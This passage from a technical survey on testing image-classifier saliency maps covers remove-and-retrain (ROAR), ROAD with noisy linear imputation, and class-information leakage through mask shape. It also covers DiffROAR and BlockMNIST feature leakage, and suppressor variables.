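Retraining the whole network takes a lot of computation and makes it easiest for the new network to use other evidence. Cai and colleagues propose retraining only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. They use a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 100. The earlier layers don't change, so the result better reflects the original network.

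Retraining only the last layer leaves much of the artefact damage in place. With 90 per cent of ImageNet pixels removed at random, a ResNet-50 retrained this way was 12.98 per cent accurate, whereas Hooker and colleagues measured 0.5 per cent without retraining and 63.53 per cent with full retraining. Even with 10 per cent of the pixels removed at random, accuracy was 60.92 per cent, compared with about 73 per cent after full retraining.

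Cai and colleagues score a map by the area between two curves. One ranks pixels by signed score and removes the lowest first, while the other ranks them by magnitude and removes the largest first. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 on ResNet-50 but 3.31 on Swin-T, a vision transformer, where its curves were hardly distinguishable from those of a random order. A smoothed version scored about 30 on both networks. They suggest that the straight path from the baseline to the image may be the problem, either because most of it lies where the gradient is nearly flat or because contributions along it cancel out. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives both inputs a score of zero, yet resetting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

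Another option is to leave the test network unchanged and give less weight to unfamiliar images. In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) multiply the class probability at each step of top-first removal by a score between 0 and 1 for how closely the masked image resembles the training images. The score is meant to correct for networks that remain overconfident on unfamiliar images. But a smaller area under the probability curve counts as better in this test, so a map whose holes look strange sooner gets a better result. The correction therefore worsens the problem of artefacts making a map look good.

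Training a network once on damaged images, before any map exists, avoids ROAR's repeated retraining and treats all maps alike. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with a random half of the patches missing, and its predictions then changed much less often as they removed patches. In 2023, Brocki and Chung used the same approach for the second network on which their signed rankings improved. The tester can also compute the maps on this network, so the maps describe the network being tested. The results still don't apply to an ordinary network trained on intact photographs, which may rely on different pixels.

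Retraining may be unnecessary for vision transformers, because the tester can leave patches out, much as Poolpol and colleagues did with breast scans. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer trained on intact images kept most of its predictions when they left patches out, and that training it on images with missing patches made little difference. They also repeated the comparison of four LIME explanations on the transformer. Its predictions changed fastest when they removed patches in the order given by its own explanation, and next fastest when they used the explanation for a transformer of the same design trained from a different starting point. Using the ResNet's explanation or the random one had little effect.

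## Class information carried by the shape of the removed region

Retraining makes masked images familiar to the network, but it also lets the network learn from the masks. If every removed pixel is replaced with the same mean colour, the removed region is easy to find, and its outline can reveal the class even though the original pixels are gone.

The shape of the removed region can reveal an image's class. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) call this class information leakage in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Their example is a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good saliency map ranks the object's pixels highest, so removing the highest-ranked pixels first leaves a hole on the left of every "left" image and on the right of every "right" image. A retrained network can classify all of them correctly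 from the position of the hole. Because accuracy does not fall, the remove-and-retrain test gives the map a very poor score, even though the map found exactly the right pixels.

In bottom-first removal, leaked class information improves the map's score, because higher accuracy counts as better. Suppose a useless map ranks pixels so that they are removed from the top of the image downwards for one class and from the bottom upwards for the other. A retrained network can again identify the class from where pixels are missing, so the map gets the best possible score.

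A leak raises accuracy whether the highest- or lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so part of it cancels in the accuracy gap. With half the pixels removed, the top and bottom masks are exact complements, so they contain the same information about the class. The cancellation is incomplete because accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. In the left-or-right example, both orders reach 100 per cent, so even a perfect map has a gap of zero.

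The problem had already come up in systems that train two networks together, one to select input features and one to predict the class from the selection. *Hide&Seek* (2026) credits Jethani and colleagues with identifying it in these systems in 2021. If there are at least as many features as classes, the selecting network can assign each class its own feature and signal the class by which feature it keeps.

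Masks contain class information partly because testers often compute each map for the image's true label. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) describes the same leak in text. If the word "and" is slightly more common in positive reviews, a map for the positive class may rank it higher, and a missing "and" is then evidence that the review is positive. The paper still uses the true label, because removing words that support a wrong prediction would help the model, and the result would then depend on the model's accuracy as well as the map's quality.

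### Separating the mask from the pixel values

Mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. It is zero if the variables are independent, and 1 bit if $X$ is one of two equally common classes and $Y$ always determines which.

Rong and colleagues use mutual information as a stand-in for the accuracy that a retrained network can reach. With two equally common classes, the best possible classifier has an accuracy within

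$$\frac{1 + I}{2} \le \text{Acc} \le H_2^{-1}(1 - I),$$

where $I$ is the information about the class and $H_2(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, inverted for $p$ between ½ and 1. Half a bit, for example, allows an accuracy between 75 and 89 per cent.

Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask, and $x'$ the image after the tester has removed and filled the pixels. We can add up the class information in $x'$ and $M$ together by starting with either one:

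$$I(C;x') + I(C;M|x') = I(C;M) + I(C;x'|M).$$

A vertical bar means that the variable after it is already known. Rearranging gives the identity on which Rong and colleagues base their analysis:

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'|M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M|x').$$

- $I(x';C)$ is the evaluation outcome, or how much the filled image reveals about the class.
- $I(C;x'|M)$ is the feature information, which is what the pixel values add once the mask is known. Rong and colleagues want the test to measure this term.
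- $I(C;M)$ is the mask information, or how much the mask reveals by itself.
- $I(C;M|x')$ is what the mask would still add after the filled image is known. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator because it offsets the mask information.

In the left-or-right example, suppose the top-ranked pixels cover the whole object and the background is unrelated to the class. The values of the terms, in bits, then depend on whether the filling leaves a visible hole.

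| Filling | Outcome | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Invisible repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the removed pixels are filled with a constant colour, the mask can be inferred from the filled image. Knowing the mask separately then adds nothing, so the mitigator is zero and all the mask information ends up in the outcome. The remedy is to fill the pixels in a way that makes the mask hard to infer, keeping $I(x';M)$ as small as possible. This quantity usually can't be zero, because an image and a mask that both depend on the class must share some information.

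The identity has a weakness when the mask and the remaining pixels contain the same information. If the tester removes the background in the left-or-right example and keeps the object, the remaining pixels and the mask each reveal the class on their own, so the feature information is zero. High mask information therefore does not mean that the remaining pixels are uninformative.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines label leakage in a way that avoids this problem. A selection leaks the label only if knowing how the features were chosen changes the class probabilities implied by their values. Keeping the object is not a leak by this definition, because its pixels already determine the class.

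### A network trained on masks alone

Rong and colleagues tested how much class information real masks contain by training a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. The masks came from eight kinds of saliency map: integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each used alone or combined with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad. With masks from smoothed integrated gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images.

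A small network of three convolutional layers, trained to tell replaced pixels from original ones, made almost no errors with mean replacement. A retrained classifier can therefore easily extract the class information in the mask. It is less clear how much of this information the classifier uses, since the remaining pixels may contain the same evidence.

The maps' rankings fit the leakage explanation. With mean replacement and retraining, smoothed integrated gradients came last of the four integrated-gradient maps in top-first removal and first in bottom-first removal. Rong and colleagues then ranked all eight maps at each fraction of pixels removed and compared the rankings from the two removal orders using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was −0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without it, so a map's rank in one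 order did not predict its rank in the other.

The pixel ranking is another possible cause besides leakage. Rong and colleagues took their map settings from Hooker and colleagues, so they may also have ranked the pixels in the basic maps by signed score. Cai and colleagues blame this kind of ranking for misleading results after retraining.

### Noisy linear imputation

Rong and colleagues' alternative to mean replacement fills each hole from the pixels around it. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between pixel values is 0.89 for direct neighbours (above, below, left and right) and 0.82 for diagonal ones. The method, noisy linear imputation, works as follows:

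1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets its value to a weighted average of its eight neighbours. Each direct neighbour has a weight of 1/6 and each diagonal neighbour a weight of 1/12, so the weights add up to 1.
2. Insert the known values of neighbours that are still in the image. Neighbours that have also been removed stay in the equation as unknowns.
3. Solve all the equations together. Each contains at most nine pixels, so the system is sparse and a computer can solve it quickly even when many pixels are missing.
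4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each solution. Without noise, every filled pixel would be an exact average of its neighbours, and a network could learn to detect this.

If a single pixel is missing, its direct neighbours are all 0.6 and its diagonal neighbours are all 0.3, then its value before noise is

$$4 \times \tfrac{1}{6} \times 0.6 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{12} \times 0.3 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5.$$

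The filled-in values of adjacent missing pixels depend on each other. Suppose a vertical edge separates a dark area with value 0.3 from a bright area with value 0.9, and the tester removes two adjacent pixels, one on each side of the edge. The equations for their values are $u = v/6 + 0.35$ and $v = u/6 + 0.65$, which give $u \approx 0.47$ and $v \approx 0.73$. The row that was 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 becomes 0.3, 0.47, 0.73, 0.9, so the edge is blurred but still visible.

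The three-layer network was much worse at detecting pixels filled in this way. The two removal orders also agreed much better, with their rank correlation rising to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Smoothed integrated gradients now ranked first among the four integrated-gradient maps in both orders.

Retraining also made less difference to the rankings. The correlation between retrained and unretrained rankings rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for top-first removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for bottom-first removal. Rong and colleagues concluded that testers can skip retraining and named the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one kind of map with ROAD took 33 seconds, against 3,903 seconds with mean replacement and retraining. Mean replacement without retraining took 18 seconds, so the saving comes from skipping retraining, while interpolation adds a little time.

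### Why the filling matters to a network that is not retrained

A network trained only on intact photographs cannot have learned which removed regions go with which class, so the kind of leakage in the left-or-right example can't explain why agreement without retraining rose from 0.01 to 0.58. Rong and colleagues' accuracies for smoothed integrated gradients, with half the pixels removed, suggest a different cause. The gaps are calculated from these accuracies.

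| Network | Filling | Top-first (%) | Bottom-first (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Mean | 74.95 | 81.34 | 6.39 |
| Retrained | Interpolation | 67.52 | 81.31 | 13.79 |
| Not retrained | Mean | 14.67 | 57.59 | 42.92 |
| Not retrained | Interpolation | 45.63 | 80.97 | 35.34 |

For the retrained network, interpolation lowers top-first accuracy by 7 points and leaves bottom-first accuracy unchanged. We would expect this if interpolation removes class information carried by the region's shape and bottom-first accuracy is already near its maximum. For the network that is not retrained, interpolation raises accuracy by 31 points in one order and 23 in the other. Removing class information can't raise accuracy, so the gain probably occurs because the filled images look more like the network's training images. Consistent with this, its bottom-first accuracy is within half a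 point of the retrained network's.

The choice of filling also affected the rankings more without retraining, when the network could not have learned to use class information in the masks. Without retraining, the rankings under mean replacement and under interpolation had a correlation of only 0.43 for top-first removal and 0.10 for bottom-first removal. With retraining, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.87.

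A network that was never trained on masked images might still recognise a bird from the outline of the removed region, because a bird-shaped patch of uniform colour is a silhouette. Rong and colleagues did not test for this.

Further results in their appendices weaken the link between hiding the mask and getting the two orders to agree. They filled the holes using a generative adversarial network, which produces more natural-looking patches and hid the mask better than interpolation did. Yet the correlation between the orders was only 0.32 with retraining and −0.07 without. They point out that a generative network can add features that were never in the image, such as a new pattern on a dog's coat.

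They also repeated the comparison on Food-101, whose photographs are much larger. With retraining, interpolation raised the correlation between the orders from −0.26 to 0.26. Without retraining, as in the ordinary occlusion test, interpolation lowered it from 0.32 to −0.03. The accuracy curves on this dataset are often close together, so small differences can change the ranking. Retrained and unretrained rankings still agreed well, with a correlation of 0.81 in each order. The evidence for skipping retraining is therefore stronger than the evidence that interpolation makes the two orders agree.

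The two removal orders can rank maps differently and both be right because, as Rong and colleagues acknowledge, a map may be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels. In their data, the sign of the accuracy gap was more stable than the ranking from a single order. With half the pixels removed, the gap for smoothed integrated gradients was positive under both fillings, with and without retraining, while the gap for smoothed guided backpropagation was negative in all four cases (between −0.65 and −5.13 points). Yet guided backpropagation scored slightly better than integrated gradients on top-first removal alone, with mean replacement and retraining.

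### What interpolation leaves in the image

Interpolation hides a hole by filling it in from the surrounding pixels, so it can also restore some of the information the tester meant to remove. The blurred edge in the example above is a small case of this. The effect is strongest when the missing pixels are scattered, because each has intact neighbours.

Trędowicz and colleagues measured how much class information the shape of the removed region can carry. They kept 10 per cent of each image's pixels, interpolated the rest, and recorded the probability that a small vision transformer assigned to the correct class.

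| Pixels kept | Probability of the correct class (%) |
|---|---|
| Top tenth of their own map | 58.8 |
| Random, scattered | 51.6 |
| Top tenth by integrated gradients | 28.3 |
| A box in the centre | 13.5 |

A random map did far better than integrated gradients and nearly as well as the best map. Interpolation works best when the known pixels are scattered, because they coarsely sample the whole picture and so allow a blurred copy to be rebuilt. The centre box leaves most of the image with no known pixels nearby. Scattered holes tend to do extra damage in the ordinary test with mean replacement, but they do too little damage with interpolation. This raises accuracy in both removal orders, so a map with scattered high scores looks worse when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and better when the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first.

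A map can also favour a class through the pixel values it selects, even if the shape of the mask carries no class information. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a map computed for the predicted class can make that class look more likely than the full image does by leaving out evidence for other classes. This can affect a network that is not retrained, and hiding the holes doesn't prevent it. When Trędowicz and colleagues removed the lowest-ranked pixels first, the class probability for signed maps rose above its value on the intact image as interpolation replaced the most negative pixels.

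These effects may explain why the two orders disagreed in their larger comparison of ten methods on a vision transformer, with interpolation and no retraining. Integrated gradients ranked first in bottom-first removal and sixth in top-first removal. The two best methods in top-first removal ranked seventh and eighth in bottom-first removal. The rank correlation between the two orders, calculated from the methods' scores, is about −0.3.

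Hsieh and colleagues found that agreement under interpolation also varies between networks. Agreement was high on ImageNet, but the correlation was −0.02 on brain scans classified by the EfficientNet-B0 network. They also found that interpolation can create a false gap between the curves for a random order. For sound recordings turned into spectrograms (images of frequency over time), the normalised area between these curves was 0.088 with interpolation and 0.002 with zero filling.

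In *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2024) object to any test that removes whole pixels and retrains, whatever values replace those pixels. In their simplified model, two images stay distinguishable as long as one informative pixel remains, so accuracy falls only when all the informative pixels have been removed. Suppose two images differ by 1 in one pixel and by 2 in another. A map that scores these pixels 1 and 2 respectively gets the same result as a map that scores them 2 and 1, because accuracy falls only after both pixels are removed.

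Park and colleagues instead subtract the map itself from the image and retrain, which changes many pixels gradually. This also leaks class information, because a retrained network can recognise traces of the subtracted map and infer the class from them. The researchers therefore use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn the result back into a realistic image.

### Training on random masks instead

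The leak can occur only if the masks in the training images are related to the classes, and random masks are not. Park and colleagues describe a test by Jethani and colleagues, called Eval-X, that trains one network on images in which each pixel has a 50 per cent chance of being masked. The network learns to cope with holes without learning to link them to a class. The training on random holes that Brocki and Chung used in 2023 has the same advantage.

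*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the existing network on random masks. To test a map, it uses the map to guide a random choice of pixels to remove, keeping the masks similar to those used in fine-tuning. It uses the same fine-tuned network for every map but, as with any retraining, the results apply to that network rather than the original.

A tester can also use a task where the mask is unrelated to the class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) designs its test so that the mutual information between mask and class is close to zero, which removes the leak of class information instead of hiding it by filling in the removed pixels.

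### How papers from 2026 use ROAD

ROAD is now a common check on new saliency methods, usually alongside a test with a constant filling. Schinagl and colleagues used it because they had trained their maps to do well at deletion and insertion. Their method also had the largest ROAD gap of the methods they compared on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, so its advantage was not limited to the fillings it was trained on.

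*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports the ROAD gap on ImageNet for three networks. Its variant of integrated gradients had the largest gap on all three (0.267, 0.301 and 0.310), although an older variant that uses blurring did slightly better on two of them when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first. The paper's stated reason for using ROAD is that the shape of the removed region can leak class information. Since ROAD does not retrain the classifiers, protection against images unlike their training data would have been a better reason.

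Some papers report only part of the test. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses only top-first removal and cites Rong and colleagues for the claim that both orders give the same results. The original correlations of 0.61 and 0.58 do not support this claim, and the Food-101 results contradict it.

Trędowicz and colleagues report both removal orders in an appendix, but their main ROAD result is the class probability with only the top 10 per cent of pixels kept. Their method scores highest on that measure, at 74.2 per cent, and the next best scores 56.4. Subtracting their top-first areas from their bottom-first areas instead gives their method a gap of 40.5 points, which ranks fourth. iGOS++, which also searches for a mask by optimisation, has the largest gap, at 48.8 points.

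The two removal orders can also produce identical rankings, as they did when *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) compared nine methods on satellite images of burnt land. The paper describes ROAD as a way to reduce some of the artefacts of removing features rather than eliminate every distribution shift.

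## Tests of the gap where the informative pixels are known

In 2021 Shah and colleagues measured a version of the accuracy gap that uses retraining on four sets of images. For some networks, ranking pixels by the input gradient did worse than ranking them at random. It is hard to tell with ordinary images whether the map, the network or the test caused such a result, so they built a dataset in which they knew where the informative pixels were. Other researchers have since built similar datasets from noise, logical rules and simple shapes.

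### DiffROAR

Their measure is called DiffROAR. Suppose an image has $d$ input values. The tester keeps the $k$ highest-ranked values in every training and test image, sets the rest to zero, trains a new network of the same design and records its accuracy, $P_{\text{top}}(k)$. Doing the same with the $k$ lowest-ranked values gives $P_{\text{bot}}(k)$, and

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = P_{\text{top}}(k) - P_{\text{bot}}(k).$$

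Keeping the top $k$ values is the same as removing the bottom $d-k$. If $A'_B$ and $A'_T$ are the accuracies of retrained networks after bottom-first and top-first removal, then $P_{\text{top}}(k) = A'_B(d-k)$ and $P_{\text{bot}}(k) = A'_T(d-k)$, so

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = A'_B(d-k) - A'_T(d-k) = G'(d-k).$$

DiffROAR is therefore the accuracy gap at removal level $d-k$, measured after retraining. A value reported for 10 per cent of the pixels kept is the gap for 90 per cent removed. Shah and colleagues depart from the usual test by ranking each colour value separately, so a pixel can lose its red value and keep its blue one.

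They trained some networks in the standard way and others adversarially. Adversarial training replaces each training image with a slightly altered copy. The alteration is chosen to raise the network's error as much as possible within a limit $\epsilon$ on its size. These networks resist such changes but are less accurate on unaltered images. For two of the datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), they used simple networks with two fully connected hidden layers. ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes. The table shows the sign of DiffROAR for rankings by gradient magnitude, averaged over five runs.

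| Images | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Fully connected | Positive | Positive and much larger |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | About zero at most levels | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | Negative with less than 40% kept | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet-18 | Negative with less than 40% kept | Positive |

For the two standard ResNets, new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest when the tester removed more than 60 per cent of the image. For three other convolutional designs, the accuracy gap between the top and bottom pixels was close to zero or slightly negative. With 20 per cent of the pixels kept, the gap was about −5 points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11, compared with roughly 15 for adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training with a larger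 $\epsilon$ gave a larger gap on all four datasets. For one adversarially trained SVHN network, accuracy was about 40 points higher with the top 5 per cent of the pixels than with the bottom 5 per cent.

Part of the poor result for standard networks comes from ranking by magnitude. When Shah and colleagues multiplied each derivative by the sign of its input and ranked pixels by the signed result, a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better than with magnitudes, at least when fewer than half the pixels were kept.

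Shah and colleagues also computed the gap without retraining. The standard ResNets still failed and the adversarially trained ones still passed, but the fully connected networks passed with either kind of training. Shah and colleagues took this disagreement with the retrained results as a sign that unfamiliar images make the test unreliable without retraining, and preferred the latter. The disagreement could also arise because a retrained network may learn from pixels that the original ignored. ROAR has the same weakness, and Shah and colleagues list it as DiffROAR's main limitation.

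The large gaps for adversarially trained networks also need some caution, because some of the accuracy could come from the shape of the removed region. Shah and colleagues argued that the filling could not affect the result, since it was the same for every class, and they got the same results on CIFAR-10 when they filled with random noise. But neither filling hides the shape, so class information could still leak in the way that Rong and colleagues described a year later. In the examples from ImageNet-10, the top-ranked pixels of adversarially trained networks preserved the outline of a fruit or the face of a monkey.

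### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Each image in the BlockMNIST dataset has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square pattern of lines that is the same for both classes, so it is uninformative about the label. Shah and colleagues wanted the images to resemble photographs in that the object can appear in different places and the background contains simple patterns, such as edges, that also occur in the object.

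Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of the test images correctly. When Shah and colleagues set the whole null block to zero, almost no predictions changed. This is itself an occlusion test, and it shows that the predictions don't depend on that block. Yet the gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

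They attribute this to feature leakage, in which the gradient for one image also marks places where the signal appears in other images. To test this, they made a second dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the upper block. The gradients of standard networks trained on these images highlighted the digit but not the null block. These networks had also learned to detect digits only at the top, since their accuracy fell from 100 to about 55 per cent when the digit moved to the bottom.

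Leakage also appeared with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits. Shah and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the noise in the gradients was left over from the network's random starting weights, because after training the gradients were at least ten times as large as before and uncorrelated with their earlier values.

The gradient correctly describes how the logit would change if a pixel changed, and drawing part of a digit in the null block might well change the logit. The error is to read a bright null block as evidence that the pattern already there matters to the prediction. Shah and colleagues grant that leakage seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually want a saliency map to show which parts of the given image matter.

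Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation leaked in the same way on standard networks. So did maps made by covering one patch at a time, which is more surprising because these maps record the effect of actually removing pixels. Covering part of the null block must have shifted the network's output scores somewhat, even though blanking the whole block hardly ever changed the prediction. Whether the null block matters therefore depends partly on whether the tester measures scores or accuracy.

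Researchers still use BlockMNIST, though some attribute leakage to a fault in the network instead of the map. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) uses it to study how far a model relies on irrelevant features. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) says that networks treat irrelevant patterns as predictive, and reports that editing a network with a single corrected example substantially reduces leakage without sacrificing accuracy. The original check with a blank null block is evidence against this explanation, at least for predictions.

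### Why a standard network leaks

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can result from ordinary training. Their proof uses a simplified dataset in which an image is a row of $d$ blocks:

$$x = [\eta g_1,\ \ldots,\ y u^* + \eta g_j,\ \ldots,\ \eta g_d].$$

The label $y$ is 1 or −1, the unit vector $u^*$ is the signal, and each $g_i$ is random noise of length at most 1, scaled by a small number $\eta$. The signal's position $j$ is random but always in the first half of the row, so the second half contains only noise.

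The network has one hidden layer, whose units compute $\max(0, \langle r, x\rangle + b)$ for some weights $r$ and bias $b$, and its output is a weighted sum of these units. The proof assumes infinitely many hidden units. It builds on a theorem by Chizat and Bach, which states that if gradient descent converges for such a network, it converges to a max-margin classifier. This is the classifier that, for weights of a fixed total size, gives the largest possible margin to the example it finds hardest. The result is that for $\eta < 1/(10d)$ there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same nonzero size in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and is zero in all the others. The proof has four steps:

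1. Propose a candidate with only two kinds of hidden unit. Let $z$ be the vector with a copy of $u^*$ in each of the first $d/2$ blocks and zeros elsewhere. One kind of unit has weights proportional to $z$ and the other has weights proportional to $-z$. They have equal positive biases and opposite output weights.
2. Find the hardest examples for this candidate. Without noise, $y\langle z, x\rangle$ is 1. Noise can lower it to $1 - \eta d/2$ at worst, if it points against the signal in all of the first $d/2$ blocks. Because $\eta$ is small, the result is still positive.
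3. Show that no other hidden unit would do better on these hardest examples. If a unit has a negative weight on some block, making it positive helps. If two blocks have unequal weights, replacing both weights with their average does no harm and uses less total weight. The best units therefore weight all $d/2$ blocks equally, as the candidate does, which makes the candidate a max-margin classifier.
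4. Read off the gradient. The candidate's output depends on the image only through $\langle z, x\rangle$, so its gradient is a multiple of $z$.

The simplest case has ten blocks of one number each and no noise, so an image has a 1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros everywhere else. The candidate network then computes $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$, up to a constant factor. All five positions have the same gradient because changing any of them changes the sum equally. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved as the theorem predicts. They had the same gradients as a linear model, which cannot pick out the signal in each image, although they could have learned a function whose gradient does.

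The theorem proves that one such max-margin classifier exists, but not that training always finds it. It also applies only when noise is very low ($\eta$ below 0.01 for ten blocks) and the network has one hidden layer. It makes leakage in a ResNet plausible but doesn't prove it.

The same example suggests why adversarial training helps. Shah and colleagues trained networks to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every position. A network that adds up the positions would fail, because such changes can lower the sum of five positions by 1.75, which turns a 1 into −0.75 and reverses the prediction. They conjecture that adversarial training instead leads to hidden units that each respond to a single position, and only if its value exceeds a third of the full signal. The units for empty positions are then inactive, so only the signal has a gradient. They proved that such a network has this gradient,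 but not that adversarial training produces such a network. In their experiment, the gradients of the adversarially trained network singled out the signal.

### What leakage does to the accuracy gap

In the ten-position example we can calculate the gap exactly. Every position has a mean of zero, so replacing the signal with the mean erases it and leaves the network at chance accuracy, 50 per cent. A perfect map ranks the signal first. The leaking map gives equal scores to the first five positions, so their ranking relative to each other is arbitrary.

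If the tester removes the top $m$ positions of the leaking map, for $m$ up to 5, the chance of removing the signal is $m/5$ and accuracy falls to $1 - m/10$. Removing the bottom $m$ positions doesn't affect accuracy, so the gap is $m/10$. Above $m = 5$, the top group always includes the signal and the bottom group may include it too, so the gap shrinks to $(10-m)/10$.

| Positions removed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
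|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap for the perfect map (points) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Gap for the leaking map (points) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Retraining gives the same numbers, because a position filled with zero looks like one that was empty all along and the mask is invisible.

The leaking map has a positive gap at every level, although it is the same for every image and never shows where the signal is. It marks only the region where informative pixels tend to be, like a map that ranks the centre of every photograph highest. Testing at a single level can miss the difference between the two maps, since they are tied when half of the positions are removed.

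This kind of leakage shrinks the gap but cannot make it negative, because the signal always ties for the highest rank. It therefore can't fully explain the negative gaps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, where Shah and colleagues suspect leakage. The gap would be negative only if the gradient were smaller at the signal than elsewhere. That could happen if the logit levels off once the signal is present, as in the example by Sundararajan and colleagues where the gradient is zero at an input that matters.

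### Pixels that help without being informative

A model can depend on a pixel that has no association with the label. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and there are two inputs,

$$x_1 = y + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta,$$

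where $\eta$ is random noise. In a photograph, $x_1$ might be a pixel on the object and $x_2$ a pixel on the wall behind it, with a lamp of varying brightness shining on both. The model $f = x_1 - x_2$ subtracts the noise and recovers the label perfectly. On its own $x_2$ is useless, since its values are distributed identically in both classes.

Suppose $\eta$ follows a standard normal distribution, and a third pixel, $x_3$, contains unrelated noise and has a weight of zero. The tester replaces one pixel at a time with its mean.

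| Removed | Model output | Accuracy | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $y$ | 100% | 100% |
| $x_1$ | $-\eta$ | 50% | 50% |
| $x_2$ | $y + \eta$ | 84% | 84% |
| $x_3$ | $y$ | 100% | 100% |

Removing the suppressor lowers accuracy by 16 points, so it counts as more important than $x_3$ in the test, although neither pixel has any association with the label. Retraining makes no difference, because no model can do better than 84 per cent with $x_1$ alone. With one pixel removed, the gap is 50 points for a map that ranks the pixels $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and 34 points for a map that puts the suppressor last, in the order $x_1, x_3, x_2$.

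Wilming and colleagues derive the effect for a more general case, in which both inputs contain noise, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. The best linear classifier has weights

$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\, s_1/s_2, \qquad \alpha = \big(1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2\big)^{-1/2}.$$

Removing $x_2$ raises the model's squared error by $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$, which is positive whenever the noise is correlated. For $s_1^2 = 0.8$, $s_2^2 = 0.5$ and $c = 0.8$, one of the paper's example settings, removing $x_2$ lowers accuracy from about 97 to 87 per cent, and removing $x_1$ lowers it to 50 per cent. The suppressor $x_2$ has a slightly larger weight than the informative input $x_1$, so a gradient map ranks the suppressor first and has a gap of about −37 points. A map therefore scores worse for ranking the suppressor above the informative pixel, but better for ranking it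 above an irrelevant pixel.

The map correctly includes $x_2$ among the pixels the model relies on. The output of $x_1 - x_2$ changes when $x_2$ changes, and without $x_2$ the model gets 16 more images in every 100 wrong. A map that left $x_2$ out would be unfaithful. But the same map is wrong as an account of which pixels contain information about the class. Someone who sees the wall highlighted and concludes that walls are brighter in one class than in the other would be wrong about the data.

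Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that most people who use saliency maps are asking the second question. A radiologist might reject a good model because its map highlights tissue unrelated to cancer, when the model uses that tissue only to cancel out noise. Similarly, a hiring model may give weight to a protected attribute to remove its influence from other inputs. Haufe and colleagues want explanation methods to highlight an input only if it is statistically associated with the label. They name pixel flipping, ROAR and ROAD as tests that make maps look faithful for highlighting suppressors, because removing a suppressor inevitably makes the model worse.

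They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor, since the output $x_1 - x_2 = y$ is statistically independent of $x_2$. The answer depends on what one changes. Dimming the lamp darkens both pixels and leaves the output the same, but overwriting the wall pixel in the finished photograph changes the output because the object pixel keeps its value. An occlusion test overwrites pixels, so it measures dependence on the pixel value and not on the lamp.

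Association with the label is also an imperfect criterion, because some pixels are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two pixels is on (the XOR rule), and each pixel is on half the time. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so a criterion based on single pixels would count both as uninformative. Yet together they determine the label, and removing either one reduces accuracy to chance. The occlusion test therefore correctly identifies both as informative, but it can't distinguish such pixels from suppressors, because removing either kind lowers accuracy.

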